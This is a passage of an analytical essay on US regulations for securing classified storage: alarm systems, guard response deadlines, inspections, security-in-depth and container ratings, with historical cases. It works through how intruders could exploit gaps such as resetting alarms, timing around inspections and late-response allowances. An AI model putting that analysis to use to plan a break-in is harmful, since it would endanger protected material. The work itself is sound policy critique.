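Line security reports interference but doesn't prevent it, so a saboteur could cut the line repeatedly until people assumed it was faulty. The SCIF rules address this by requiring people to take over when the system loses line security or power, or when another fault stops it from monitoring properly. Until the system works again, either people with access to compartmented intelligence must occupy the SCIF or guards must watch the outside continuously. A technician must begin repairs within four hours of a trouble signal or a request for service.

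Some alarms send their signals over an office network, which makes them vulnerable to hackers. For SCIFs, the center requires the alarm software to run on a computer in a locked room, and the room must have its own alarm unless people are there around the clock. The owner must isolate the system from other network traffic, encrypt what it sends and log failed attempts to sign in. Contractors outside the SCIF rules need approval to send alarm signals over a data network, and the supervising agency sets the conditions case by case.

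SCIF alarms need 24 hours of backup power so that they keep working during a power cut. The Defense Department's 1997 standards called for only four hours.

#### The people who watch the screens

Contractors may monitor alarms from their own station or use a commercial company that watches many customers' alarms, a cleared fire alarm monitoring service, or another permitted option. Whichever they choose, the station must have enough staff with Secret clearances to monitor every alarmed area, under the continuous supervision of a US citizen eligible for access to Secret information.

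The operators need clearances even though they do not handle the classified material. They know when each alarm is off and decide what to do about each signal, so a dishonest operator could help an intruder by ignoring a signal.

### Who certifies the system

A contractor needs its supervising agency's approval before installing an alarm. The agency may base its decision on the SCIF rules, on its own written standards, or on UL 2050, a private standard for alarms at companies that hold classified material. UL, a product safety testing company originally called Underwriters Laboratories, developed UL 2050 with federal security agencies. UL certifies installed systems and monitoring stations separately, according to its *National Industrial Security System Certification*.

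Other laboratories can certify alarms if OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has recognized them. In its August 2026 notice, ISOO repeated that it approves alarm equipment that a recognized laboratory has tested and labeled under the relevant American standards, and confirmed that these laboratories may also certify whole installations and monitoring stations.

A contractor proves compliance with a current certificate, which the laboratory issues through the alarm company that did the work. The certificate depends partly on the alarm company's own assurance about the equipment. The laboratory checks these assurances by periodically inspecting a representative sample of installations, so some systems may go a long time without an independent inspection.

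Outsiders can't easily judge how demanding the standard is. The center requires every SCIF alarm to meet "Extent 3" of UL 2050 but leaves the definition of that level to UL. UL's *Request Document Access* restricts UL 2050 to people who need it for their regular duties, and applicants must give their citizenship and the government work they do. This restriction reasonably keeps the details from burglars, but it also keeps them from independent researchers who might find mistakes.

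### Inspection instead of an alarm

In some cases, an agency may use regular inspections instead of an alarm as its supplemental control. *Storage*, a part of ISOO's directive in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the inspector to be an employee with at least a Secret clearance. The inspector must check a container of Top Secret material every two hours and an open storage area holding Secret material every four hours. A Secret clearance is enough even for a Top Secret container because the inspector does not need to open it.

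ISOO does not specify what the inspector must examine. A sensible inspector would check that the safe is locked and look for damage or signs that someone has been there.

An inspector can catch an intruder at work only by arriving during the attempt. If an intruder needs 12 minutes to open a safe and starts at a random moment between inspections two hours apart, the chance that the next inspection comes during those 12 minutes is 12 in 120, or 10 percent. With four hours between inspections, it falls to 5 percent. An intruder who watches the building and starts just after the inspector leaves has almost no chance of being caught in the act. Inspectors can make such timing harder by varying their schedule, as long as the gap between inspections never exceeds the limit.

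Inspections are better at revealing a break-in afterward. An inspector should notice a safe with its door torn off within two hours of the break-in, so the owner can start limiting the damage early. But the employee who does the inspection needs only a clearance and may not be trained to recognize repaired steel, so a covert or surreptitious entry completed between two visits will probably go unnoticed.

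Unlike alarms, inspections can't be disabled by cutting wires, and an inspector can notice problems that sensors miss, such as a safe left unlocked. But ISOO sets no deadline for help to arrive after an inspector discovers a burglar, so the inspector may have to wait for an ordinary police response.

### When the clock starts and stops

The deadline for responding to an alarm is between 5 and 30 minutes, depending on the classification level and where the material is stored. The time is counted from the "alarm annunciation", the alert that tells the operator something is wrong. The time between the intruder's entry and the alert does not count, even if the sensors miss the intruder for an hour. This gap is normally only seconds, but an entry delay on the door could add up to half a minute in a SCIF.

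The operator's delay counts toward the responders' time limit. If an operator spends four minutes deciding whether an alarm is real, responders with a 15-minute limit have 11 minutes left to travel.

The response time ends when the responders arrive, but ISOO does not specify where they must arrive. Guards who reach the front gate of a large site may still have to drive to the right building and find the room. A company that measured to the gate would report shorter times, even though its guards would not reach the intruder any sooner. A strict supervising agency could insist on measuring to the door of the storage area.

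### Who responds, and what they must do

The responders may be the contractor's own guards, guards from the monitoring station, a hired guard service or local police. A contractor with its own monitoring station must have trained guards with Secret clearances ready to respond immediately whenever the alarm system is switched on. Guards from a commercial station need a clearance only if they have both the ability and the responsibility to access the classified material, for example because they hold keys to the building.

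If the police are the main responders, the contractor must get written assurance from the department that its officers can arrive within the required time. In places without a suitable monitoring station or guard service, the supervising agency may let a contractor connect its alarm directly to a police station. A contractor representative must then also go to the site immediately. If the police refuse to respond and nobody else is available, the agency may approve the contractor's cleared employees as the only responders.

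Responders must establish whether an intrusion has occurred and, "if possible, assist in the apprehension of the individuals involved". The regulation doesn't require them to be armed or set a minimum number of responders, so a single unarmed guard could meet the deadline. A trained team from a foreign intelligence service might not run from such a guard the way a burglar might.

#### When nothing looks wrong

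If the alarm resets within a reasonable time and there is no visible damage, the regulation does not require anyone to enter the area, and the first responders do not need security clearances. If the alarm does not reset and the responders see damage, the company must send a cleared team, and the first responders must stay until that team arrives.

This makes sense for a broken window or a faulty sensor, but a skilled intruder could exploit it. Someone who opens the lock without damaging it, closes the door and stands still might let the motion detector reset. A guard checking the door from the corridor would see nothing wrong. The guard would have met the deadline, and the intruder could resume work on the safe once the guard left, although moving might set off the alarm again. The regulation also does not specify what to do when only one of the warning signs is present, such as damage with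 an alarm that has reset.

The SCIF rules require staff to disable any feature that resets the alarm automatically and to treat every alarm as an unauthorized entry until someone has resolved it. Before the responders leave, a person with access to compartmented intelligence must inspect the inside, try to find the cause and reset the system. The inspection could find a hidden intruder whom a guard checking only the door would miss.

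### Permitted delays

The regulation requires responders to contractors' alarms to arrive within the deadline in only 80 percent of cases. It does not set a period over which to calculate that percentage, or a maximum for how late responders may be in the other 20 percent.

The allowance is reasonable for accidents and snowstorms, but a site that meets it may have less than an 80 percent chance of stopping an intruder in time. Late responses are likely to cluster at particular times, such as rush hour or during a storm, and an intruder can choose when to strike. A site whose guards are late only during the Friday evening rush could meet the requirement, and a spy could wait until then to break in.

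The supervising agency may also extend the limit for Top Secret material to as much as 30 minutes when traffic, distance or similar conditions legitimately prevent a timely response. It must document the extension on the form describing the alarm system, and the alarm certificate must include the new time. The regulation does not restrict the extension to material in containers. On a plain reading, an agency could extend even the five-minute limit for some open storage areas to 30 minutes, although this would make the protection much weaker.

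These two allowances can combine. At a site with a 30-minute extension, one response in five may take even longer without breaking the rule.

#### The one-hour report

The first responder may be a guard who is not allowed to see the classified material, so a cleared person may have to come too. If a cleared team has to respond to visible damage and does not arrive within an hour, the supervising agency must receive a report by the end of the next business day.

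Uncleared guards sent by a commercial station must stay for at least an hour unless a cleared representative of the company arrives sooner. If no representative arrives within that hour, the monitoring station must tell the supervising agency which facility was involved, when the alarm occurred and whom it contacted. The hour starts when the guard arrives, so if the guard takes 15 minutes, a representative can arrive 75 minutes after the alarm without causing a report.

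The guard may then leave, unless the rule about visible damage requires a longer wait. The report helps the agency identify a company that neglects its alarms, but it does not protect the material that night. A company whose representatives live far away would do better to train someone who lives nearby.

### Response times for SCIFs

The response time for a SCIF depends on how the occupants store their material when they leave. In closed storage, they lock it in approved containers, and in open storage they may leave it out. The center's current specification gives responders 15 minutes for closed storage. For open storage, they have 15 minutes if the SCIF has security-in-depth, meaning extra layers of protection that make earlier detection likely, and five minutes if it doesn't. A 2026 draft standard for protecting AI model weights adopts these response times.

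An ordinary SCIF wall has three layers of gypsum wallboard on metal or wooden studs. For open storage without security-in-depth, where the five-minute limit applies, the center recommends adding steel mesh or half-inch plywood. In the same specification, it refers builders to these two designs for SCIFs abroad that must withstand five minutes of forced entry.

The five minutes that the wall holds and the five minutes that responders have to arrive normally run one after the other. The center requires the sensors to be inside the SCIF unless the accrediting official approves others. If the motion sensors detect an intruder only after the wall is open, the intruder has up to five minutes alone with whatever is on the desks. The stronger wall does not ensure that anyone arrives in time, but it does make the break-in slower and noisier.

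The center is stricter about open storage abroad. At sites outside US diplomatic missions, responders have five minutes for open storage, even though security-in-depth is compulsory there. The center also wants open storage at these sites only where cleared Americans are present around the clock. Closed storage still has a 15-minute limit.

A person with access to compartmented intelligence must follow the first responders to the SCIF within 60 minutes of the alarm signal, or within another time the accrediting official approves. The hour for a commercial station's guards, by contrast, starts when they arrive. The response rules for SCIFs also have no equivalent of the 80 percent allowance.

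These response limits come from the 2020 version of the specification or an earlier one. The latest public version, 1.5.1, dates from July 2021 and changed only the chapter on sharing SCIFs with close allies. Stolley and colleagues reported that the 2025 changes to SCIF standards require a faster response to radio-frequency security incidents, but they mentioned no new deadline for break-ins. Fisher reported none in July 2026 either.

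### False alarms and the final record

Nearly every alarm that guards answer is false, because real break-ins are rare and sensors can react to a draft, an animal or a failing part. The Defense Department's 1997 standards counted nuisance alarms as one kind of false alarm. In a nuisance alarm, a working sensor reacts to something unrelated to an intrusion, such as a mouse running past a motion detector. Identifying nuisance alarms helps technicians choose the right fix, because they can move a working sensor away from a nuisance but must repair or replace a faulty one.

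After many false alarms, guards may respond more slowly or stop checking carefully. This habit contributed to the poor response when protesters broke into the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee in 2012. An intruder can exploit it by setting off the alarm on several nights and breaking in once the guards expect to find nothing.

The center limits false alarms to one every 30 days for each separately controlled part of a SCIF's alarm. If there are more, technicians must find and fix the cause. Guards could still answer 12 false alarms a year from a single SCIF, and might never meet an intruder there in their whole career.

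A written record of each alarm at a contractor's site must be kept for 12 months. It includes when the station received the alarm, what kind of alarm it was, who responded, when they left and arrived, and what they did. A supervising agency can use these records to check whether responders met the 80 percent requirement and whether the late responses came at the same hour or from the same guards.

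DCSA does not ask for such a calculation when it approves an open storage area. On its checklist, the company enters a response time in minutes and states whether it tests its response procedures and keeps records. The company does not have to report how often responders have arrived on time. A new site would have no such history, but companies use the same form to update existing areas.

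## Which protections may replace which, and what each combination can stop

Whether a storage place needs an alarm, and how quickly guards must answer it, depends on what else protects the material. An agency may send an employee to inspect a safe holding Top Secret papers instead of installing an alarm, but inspections can't replace the alarm if the papers are left on desks in an open storage area. The table gives the permitted combinations from the eCFR's *§ 2001.43 Storage* as of July 2026, except for the Top Secret vault entry, which comes from ISOO's notice of August 2026.

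| | Approved container | Vault | Open storage area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | One of: inspection every 2 hours; alarm with responders within 15 minutes; security-in-depth and an FF-L-2740 lock | The same choice as for a container | With security-in-depth: alarm with responders within 15 minutes. Without it: within 5 minutes |
| Secret | Nothing more | Nothing more | Security-in-depth, and either inspection every 4 hours or an alarm with responders within 30 minutes |
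| Confidential | Nothing more | Nothing more | Nothing more |

Security-in-depth relaxes other requirements more in some of these combinations than in others. It replaces both the alarm and the inspections for a Top Secret container with a modern lock, but only gives responders ten more minutes for a Top Secret open storage area. A Secret open storage area must have security-in-depth, which doesn't replace any other protection there.

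Read literally, ISOO's rules would let some rooms hold Top Secret papers but not Secret ones. A room without security-in-depth may hold Top Secret papers if guards can arrive within five minutes, but ISOO requires security-in-depth wherever Secret material is in open storage. ISOO can hardly have intended this, because the paragraph on Secret material also lets agencies store it the same way as Top Secret. The Department of Defense's storage manual (2022), in an edition with Air Force additions, avoids the problem by listing the Top Secret methods as a separate option for Secret material.

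The regulation is also unclear about vaults. It allows vaults for Top Secret material but lists supplemental controls only for containers and open storage areas. Earlier versions specified controls for vaults too. ISOO's *National Security Information* (1982) required an alarm and a response force for a Top Secret vault, and ISOO's *Safeguarding Classified National Security Information* (1999) required an alarm with responders within 15 minutes. The 2026 notice, which repeats one from 2012, applies the container options to vaults. This is looser than the 1999 rule because an agency may now inspect a vault instead of fitting an alarm. The Defense Department's manual was looser still in 2022, when it listed a vault as sufficient by itself. A security officer who read only the manual might leave a Top Secret vault with neither an alarm nor inspections.

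### Who decides that security-in-depth exists

The eCFR defines security-in-depth as "a determination by the agency head" that a facility has layered, complementary controls sufficient to deter and detect unauthorized entry and movement. A site with two fences and a dozen guards therefore does not legally have security-in-depth until the agency head makes that determination.

ISOO's examples of suitable controls are fences, checks on employees and visitors, alarms, random guard patrols outside working hours, and video monitoring. It doesn't set a minimum number of layers or a test of whether they work. These controls would give very different amounts of warning of a break-in at night. A receptionist who checks badges would have gone home, a fence gives no warning unless a guard or sensor is monitoring it, and a camera that only records is useful only after the break-in.

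An agency head may also delegate the decision. The Air Force has delegated it to the security executives of its major commands and to the commanders and directors under them. The Department of Defense first requires a risk assessment that covers local threats, existing controls, how easily someone could reach the container, the value of the information, and the costs and benefits of further measures. The Air Force also requires commanders to document the assessment and the finding. An inspector can criticize that record, but much still depends on the judgment of one commander, who may also be the person who would have to find the money for an alarm.

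The Defense Department is stricter about rooms with equipment for SIPRNet, the Secret-level network. STIG Viewer's *Information Security (INFOSEC)* (2026), part of the department's checklist, requires the senior agency official for security to approve the finding in writing, in a document that addresses the particular room. A general statement that the base is well guarded would not be enough.

Once an agency has approved a facility for classified work, any other agency that wants to work there at the same level must accept the approval without asking for upgrades, unless the approval involved a waiver or another exception. A finding of security-in-depth requires no waiver or other exception, so an agency that would have judged the building differently has little ground for demanding a faster response.

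#### What the layers are worth in minutes

The rules for SCIFs connect security-in-depth more directly to time. The Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) defines it as factors, accepted by the accrediting official, that make it more likely that an intruder will be detected before penetrating the SCIF. At least one layer must come from an official list. The Intelligence Community requires security-in-depth for SCIFs abroad because the threat is greater there.

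The U.S. Army prefers to detect trespassers outside a vault, according to *AR 380-5 Appendix H Classified Document and Materiel Storage*, because a response at that point should keep them from getting in. It therefore calls for frequent patrols or electronic surveillance of the areas next to an unattended vault. It accepts sensors that react to an attack on the vault itself, such as vibration detectors, only if they leave enough time to respond before the barrier gives way.

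Security-in-depth allows responders 15 minutes instead of 5 to reach a Top Secret open storage area. Let *R* be their response time, *T* the time from the room alarm until the intruders leave with the papers, and *W* the extra warning from the outer layers. Responders arrive in time if *R* < *T* + *W*, so when *R* rises from 5 minutes to 15, protection stays the same only if *W* is at least 10 minutes.

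On a large base, the outer layers might provide that much. Intruders who set off a sensor on a fence half a mile away would need about ten minutes to walk to the building. In a downtown office tower, the outermost layer might be a lobby two minutes from the room by elevator. An official could find security-in-depth at both sites, and ISOO does not require anyone to estimate *W* before giving the tower's guards the longer deadline.

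### Two intruders against an alarm or an inspector

We can use the containers' ratings to estimate what each combination would stop. Suppose two people attack a container of Top Secret material. In the alarm option, the alarm goes off as they start and the guards take the full 15 minutes to arrive. In the inspection option, an employee checks the container every two hours, and the attack starts at a random moment between two visits. The times in the table are half the ratings in man-minutes, because two people share the work. The chance that a visit falls during the attack is that time divided by 120 minutes.

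| Entry by two people | Time needed | Alarm, guards after 15 minutes | Chance that an inspection falls during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced, Class 5 | 5 minutes | Guards 10 minutes late | About 4 percent |
| Forced, Class 6 | No rating | Unknown | Unknown |
| Covert, Class 5 or 6 | 15 minutes | A tie | 12.5 percent |
| Surreptitious, Class 5 or 6 | 10 hours | Guards 9¾ hours early | Certain |

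Guards who take the full 15 minutes they are allowed will arrive too late to interrupt a forced entry into a Class 5 container, which a single intruder could finish in ten minutes. Whether they interrupt a covert entry depends on the number of intruders. One person would need 30 minutes, so the guards would arrive halfway through. Two people would finish in 15 minutes, just as the guards arrived, which counts as a failure because interruption requires *D* − *E* > *R*. Where a contractor's supervising agency has extended the response limit to 30 minutes, two people could complete a covert entry 15 minutes before the guards arrived.

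A Class 6 container gives the same results as a Class 5 container for covert and surreptitious entry, but it has no forced-entry rating. An agency that wants any assurance against force needs Class 5, which provides only five minutes of protection against two people.

#### What could change these results

The calculation assumes that two people work twice as fast as one. This is fairly realistic for people with pry bars, who can attack different parts of a door, but only one person at a time can turn a dial. A surreptitious entry by manipulating the lock might therefore take two people close to 20 hours, so the table probably understates the time this method takes.

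A container may resist attack for longer than its rating, but the rating is a minimum only against the tools allowed in the tests.

Fifteen minutes is the maximum response time, though, and guards stationed in the same building might reach the room in three minutes, interrupting even a forced entry with two minutes to spare. But contractors have to meet the time limit in only 80 percent of responses, which helps intruders.

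Walls and doors also delay intruders, but they help the guards only if intruders still have to get through them after the alarm goes off. To protect a Class 5 container from two people using force, those barriers would have to add more than ten minutes of delay. Intruders also need time to leave, so guards who arrive too late to protect the container may still catch them with the papers. That would keep the information secret unless the intruders had already photographed the papers and sent the pictures to someone else.

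#### The limits of inspections

The outcome in the table's last row is less certain than it appears. Five inspections would take place during ten hours of work, but the inspector would have to see the intruders to stop them. Surreptitious entry leaves no damage to notice, and two intruders who hear footsteps can put away their tools and hide.

They could also work between inspections. If they stopped ten minutes before each inspection and resumed ten minutes after it, they would have 100 minutes of work in every two-hour interval. Six intervals would give them the ten hours they need. This assumes that they keep their progress between sessions, which seems plausible for someone working out a combination, since the combination stays the same until the owner changes it. They could spread the six sessions over several nights.

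Irregular visits would make this harder. The Defense Department describes the four-hourly inspections of Secret open storage areas as random checks. STIG Viewer (2026) lists conditions for using them instead of an alarm. The site must have a risk assessment that covers each room and weighs the cost of extra staff. Guards or employees must check every door, every window and every opening larger than 96 square inches.

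Even so, neither periodic checks nor the permitted alternative, an alarm with a 30-minute response, is likely to stop a theft from an open room. If intruders need five minutes inside, the chance that a check happens during the theft is 5 in 240, or about 2 percent, and somewhat more if checks are more frequent than the rule requires. Guards responding to the alarm would arrive 25 minutes after the intruders had finished.

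Inspections also take a lot of work. An office that works 40 hours a week leaves its container unattended for the other 128, so inspecting it every two hours means 64 inspections a week. A guard who already patrols the building can check one more safe at little cost, but a small company without guards would probably do better to buy an alarm.

### Are the three options for a Top Secret container equivalent?

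ISOO lets an agency choose any of the three options for a Top Secret container, but they clearly differ in how well they interrupt an intruder. One person entering covertly needs 30 minutes of work. An alarm with a 15-minute response brings guards in time, while an inspector who comes every two hours would arrive during the work only one time in four.

Against a quick forced entry, inspections do better than an alarm on paper. Guards who always took the full 15 minutes to respond would never interrupt two people forcing a Class 5 container, while an inspector would find them about 4 percent of the time. In practice the alarm is still likely to be better, because some guards will arrive well before the 15-minute deadline, and an unarmed employee making an inspection may not be able to stop two burglars.

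Nobody can calculate the chance that security-in-depth would interrupt an intruder, because that option sets no deadline for a response and no interval between checks. An office that closes at 6 p.m. and opens at 8 a.m. is empty for 14 hours, and two people need only ten for a surreptitious entry if the work divides evenly. Unless a patrol or another layer of security interrupts them, the container's rating does not guarantee that it will still be secure in the morning. Over a weekend, even one person would have enough time.

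This may explain why ISOO requires an FF-L-2740 lock only with security-in-depth. The other two options bring a person to the container at known times, so a weak lock matters less. If nobody has to come, the lock must hold out for longer. (The Defense Department generally requires such locks on all its containers anyway.)

#### Making the entry known

The three options differ less if the purpose is only to discover a forced entry, because all of them eventually reveal it. They still differ in how soon the owner finds out, which matters if the safe held something like a war plan. An alarm reports the break-in at once. An inspector discovers it within two hours, or after one hour on average if it happens at a random time. With security-in-depth, a patrol might find the broken safe the same night, but at worst nobody notices until an employee next needs the safe. If intruders force it at eight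 on Friday evening, the owner may not know until eight on Monday morning, 60 hours later.

The options also differ widely in how well they detect covert and surreptitious entry. A motion detector works equally well whether or not the intruder damages anything, but an inspector who comes after the intruder has left may see nothing wrong. The effectiveness of security-in-depth depends on which layers the official accepted. Patrols and monitored cameras might reveal the intruder, but a fence probably would not.

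The alarm's advantage is smaller than this suggests, because guards who see no damage may record the alarm as false. Still, a suspicious security officer could have a qualified inspector examine the container, and without the alarm there would be no reason to do so.

So the three options are not equivalent on either measure. They differ least against forced entry, which is obvious, and most against the hidden methods that a spy would prefer. In the Defense Department's checklist for Secret rooms, STIG Viewer describes an alarm as often the best supplemental measure, because checks every four hours do not provide immediate detection and response. A site may use the checks only if its risk assessment supports them.

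The options in ISOO's storage rule arguably do not have to be equivalent everywhere, as long as each agency chooses the right one for its site. For example, a safe beside a guard post that is staffed all night may not need its own alarm. The rule does not tell agencies how to choose, but the Department of Defense's manual requires its own offices to use the risk assessment to decide whether an alarm is warranted.

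### Where the numbers came from

The choice of options would be easier to accept if a study had shown that 15 minutes is fast enough. But no published rule or manual from 1982 onward that sets or repeats these numbers shows how they were derived.

In 1982, ISOO set no time limits and let agency heads prescribe whatever supplementary controls they thought necessary for Top Secret material. The Department of Defense's *Information Security Program Regulation* (1995), a proposed rule, would have given security forces 15 minutes to reach alarmed Top Secret material on premises outside the government's control, and 45 minutes to reach Secret and Confidential material. The department said it was changing the rules because Congress had passed new requirements for locks and a senior panel had made recommendations on physical security, but it did not explain either time limit.

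The current requirements for inspections every two or four hours and responses within 5, 15 or 30 minutes were all in ISOO's 1999 rule. The United States Security Policy Board, a government body that no longer exists, prepared the rule, and ISOO published it on the board's behalf. The rule's introduction contains no reasons for the numbers. Because the rule concerned agency procedure, it did not have to go through public comment, so outsiders had no formal opportunity to ask for the reasons. The board may have had a study to support the numbers, but ISOO did not publish one with the rule.

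Later documents repeat the numbers without adding evidence for them. The Defense Department's manual describes its requirements only as "acceptable security standards." The Intelligence Community took its 15-minute and five-minute response times for SCIFs from ISOO's rules for Top Secret information, so their use for SCIFs is not independent evidence that these limits are right.

Two of the response times do match the container ratings, but probably only because they are all round numbers. Thirty man-minutes of covert entry take two people 15 minutes, which is the response time for a Top Secret container. Ten man-minutes of forced entry take them five minutes, which is the shorter response time for an open storage area. However, the five-minute limit applies to rooms where the papers are outside containers, so the container rating is irrelevant to it. And if the 15-minute limit were meant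 to let guards interrupt a covert entry, it would have to be slightly shorter.

Military engineers have a method that would produce justified numbers. The Department of Defense handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A Design Guidelines for Physical Security of Facilities* (1993) is based on research and test data and mainly covers forced entry and weapons. Engineers using this method first estimate the longest time that guards may need to arrive, then choose barriers that will hold for at least that long against the expected attack. The response time and the barrier depend on each other, so a site with slow guards needs thicker walls.

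ISOO's rule does not link the guards' response time to how long the storage can resist a break-in. It gives guards the same 15 minutes for a Class 5 container, a Class 6 container and, with security-in-depth, a room with ordinary office walls. A 15-minute response can suit at most one of these, and it does not suit the Class 5 container against two people using force.

### Deterring and detecting

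The simplest explanation is that ISOO did not write the rule to guarantee that intruders are interrupted. Its stated aim is storage under conditions "designed to deter and detect unauthorized access", with no mention of stopping an intruder before the material is lost.

The aim used to be more ambitious. In 1982, ISOO required conditions "designed to prevent unauthorized persons from gaining access", and the Defense Department still wrote about preventing access in its 1995 proposal. By 1999, ISOO had changed the wording to "deter and detect", and the Defense Department's manual now has the same phrase.

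Some of the detailed requirements changed in the same direction. In 1995, the Department of Defense proposed that the walls of a secure room both resist unauthorized entry and show evidence of it. ISOO's current standard for open storage areas requires evidence of entry but no particular level of resistance. In 1999, ISOO listed continuous protection by cleared guards or duty staff as an option for Top Secret containers, but the current rule does not include it. That option was the most likely to interrupt a quick attack, because the guards or staff were already there.

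The change of wording does not mean that storage became less secure. The 1982 directive promised prevention, yet it let agencies keep Secret papers in a steel filing cabinet closed by a bar and a padlock, and it set no deadline for responding to an alarm. The later rules were stricter on both points, although they promised less. ISOO may have changed the wording to describe more accurately what locks and alarms do.

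Deadlines for responders fit an aim of deterring and detecting break-ins, even when guards arrive too late to save the papers. Responders who arrive quickly can establish whether the alarm was real, guard a safe that is now open, and sometimes catch the intruders as they leave. The risk of arrest also helps deter people from trying. These uses answer a stronger objection, which is that the deadlines would be pointless if ISOO cared only about detection, because a recording would be enough to tell the owner about the break-in.

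The rules do provide for interrupting an intruder in one case. An intruder who wants to leave no trace needs hours, and an alarm or a patrol will probably bring someone before the work is done. An intruder in a hurry has to use force, which will alert the owner to the theft. Locks that are slow to defeat and fairly slow guards therefore make a spy choose between risking capture and revealing the theft. Revealing it matters less to a spy who has copied a secret that the owner cannot change.

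#### How much protection is too much

Some reviewers have thought that even this level of protection was excessive. The Joint Security Commission reviewed the government's security policies after the Cold War. In the chapter *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security* of its 1994 report, it concluded that many rules did not reflect the actual threat inside the United States. It cited a program manager who insisted on a separate alarm for each drawer of a five-drawer safe, although the area around the safe already had an alarm.

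The commission also noted that agencies had routinely granted exceptions to the container rules when other layers of security were in place. It found no evidence that these exceptions had compromised security, and recommended basing future policy on the same approach. Five years later, ISOO formalized much the same idea in a rule that allowed security-in-depth to replace an alarm around a Top Secret container.

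The lack of evidence is only weak reassurance, because an agency could have lost papers to a surreptitious entry without knowing it. The commission's argument about costs was stronger. One contractor estimated that replacing all the locks at its facility would cost more than $7.3 million, and the commission saw no threat that justified the expense.

In its *Executive Summary*, the commission described classified documents in locked containers, inside locked strong rooms, inside secure buildings, on fenced sites patrolled by armed guards. It called this overkill even at the height of the Cold War. Yet an agency would need this kind of arrangement if it wanted guards to arrive before two people could force a Class 5 container. The fence and patrols could give early warning, and the strong room could supply the missing ten minutes. The commission objected that hardly anyone was trying to break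 in, so its conclusion holds only while that remains true.

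## What has been lost from approved storage, and what happened afterwards

In *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security*, the Joint Security Commission reported no documented evidence that a foreign power's agent had ever broken into a classified area inside the United States, which was partly why it thought the threat at home was low. It did report many cases of cleared people removing classified information. It wrote that the great majority of past compromises involved insiders, people with authorized access who could get around the physical barriers.

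The commission's finding supports calling the storage system "proven" only in the sense that few break-ins were known in the United States up to 1994. It does not show that few occurred, or that the storage rules are the reason there were so few.

### Why a successful entry may leave no record

A surreptitious entry is by definition one that a qualified inspector would not detect. The papers are still in the drawer and the lock still works, so nobody has anything to report. The owner will learn of the theft only in some other way, perhaps from a defector, a captured spy or an enemy who seems to know what the papers say. The list of known break-ins is therefore probably least complete for the kind of entry a foreign intelligence service would prefer.

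If each successful entry has a probability *p* of ever becoming known, independently of the others, the chance that *N* entries all remain unknown is (1 − *p*)^*N*. If half of all entries become known, five entries would all remain unknown only about 3 percent of the time, so an empty record is strong evidence that there were few. If only one in ten becomes known, 28 entries would all remain unknown about 5 percent of the time. If one in a hundred does, about 300 entries would all remain unknown equally often. Nobody knows *p*, so an empty record alone can't establish that few entries occurred.

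The commission had somewhat better evidence from searches for hidden microphones. It cited a classified study of 40 years of searches at domestic facilities. The searches had found few bugs, and few problems of any kind where physical security and access controls were good. A search can find a bug months after someone hid it, whereas a spy who photographs papers leaves nothing behind. The small number of bugs found therefore suggests that few intruders got in to plant them, though the searchers may have missed some well-hidden devices. It is weaker evidence about intruders who only wanted papers.

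We can credit the rules only by comparing places that followed them with places that didn't. The commission's review of exceptions to the container rules allows a rough comparison, and it found no evidence of harm where exceptions were made either. If there are no known break-ins at the weaker cabinets or the stronger ones, the record is not evidence that the stronger ones prevented any. Perhaps hardly anyone tried to open either kind, or perhaps some people opened both kinds and nobody noticed.

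### The guard at Orly

One known theft from a vault happened in France. Robert Lee Johnson, a US Army sergeant, had worked for the KGB since 1953. According to an Army historian's account on DVIDS, the military's media service, Johnson was stationed at an Army ordnance agency in Orléans until May 1961 and gave the Soviets information about American antitank missiles. He then moved to the Armed Forces Courier Station at Orly airport, near Paris, which handled classified dispatches to and from American bases in Europe.

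Johnson's transfer to the courier center was partly luck. Damn Interesting's *The Spy Who Loved Nothing* traces it to his wife's mental breakdown, which led a sympathetic officer to move him closer to her hospital. The Supreme Allied Headquarters turned him down, and a colleague suggested guard duty at the courier center instead. But the KGB was also looking for a way in. Jushkin's *The man who handed hundreds of American secrets to the KGB*, which tells the story from the Soviet side, describes officers going through lists of agents and possible recruits among American servicemen in France. At the KGB's request, Johnson applied for a Top Secret clearance, and the Army granted it.

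Johnson took over colleagues' shifts so he could be alone in the station at night. According to Jushkin, the KGB copied a key and used a portable X-ray device to work out a lock's combination. Johnson then carried envelopes out to Soviet contacts, who drove them to the embassy in Paris, photographed the contents and brought them back.

A second guard might have stopped this, but a faster response by guards would not have, because the intruder was a guard. Some American programs used to require two people to stay close together so that neither could remove or copy material unseen. The head of US intelligence had recently dropped this rule when the Joint Security Commission cited its removal in 1994 as an example of savings.

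Even with a cleared agent alone on the night shift, the KGB needed a copied key and special equipment to get past the lock. This is a small piece of evidence that strong storage pushes spies toward recruiting insiders and makes their work harder even when they have one. A modern lock, which must resist radiological analysis for 20 man-hours, would probably have made it harder still. But Johnson could have accumulated that much time in three eight-hour night shifts, and he had many more than three.

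American authorities announced Johnson's arrest in April 1965, several years after he arrived at Orly. Until investigators learned what he had done, the owners of the stolen documents had no particular reason to change the plans or codes in them.

### Two hard drives at Los Alamos

In 2000, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, lost track of two hard drives, each about the size of a deck of cards, that belonged in one of its vaults. They were for laptops used by the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which would try to disable a terrorist's nuclear device. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*, the drives held details of American, French, Russian and Chinese weapons.

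On May 7, with a wildfire approaching the laboratory, two team members went to the vault to rescue the equipment and discovered that the drives were gone. They did not tell their superiors for 24 days. On June 16, a laboratory staff member found both drives behind a photocopier.

If the photocopier was inside the vault, the drives might never have left approved storage. *Missing Computer Data at Los Alamos?*, by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a newspaper report that the copier was in another part of the vault. Baker and Hamilton (2000), in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, place it outside the vault but within the security perimeter of the weapons design division. They are more likely to be right, since they visited the laboratory and reviewed the case for the president and the energy secretary.

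It is also unclear how long the drives were missing. The Los Angeles Times reported that an inventory had accounted for them on April 7, which would limit their absence to 70 days. Baker and Hamilton thought it quite possible that they had been missing since January. Either period was long enough for someone to copy them. *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives* (Orr, 2000) reports that the laboratory's director, John Browne, said staff had searched the division thoroughly before the drives reappeared. That might suggest that somebody put them back, but Baker and Hamilton had no proof and drew no conclusion. The newspaper that POGO quoted reported in January 2002 that the investigation had so far led to no charges.

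#### A compliant vault

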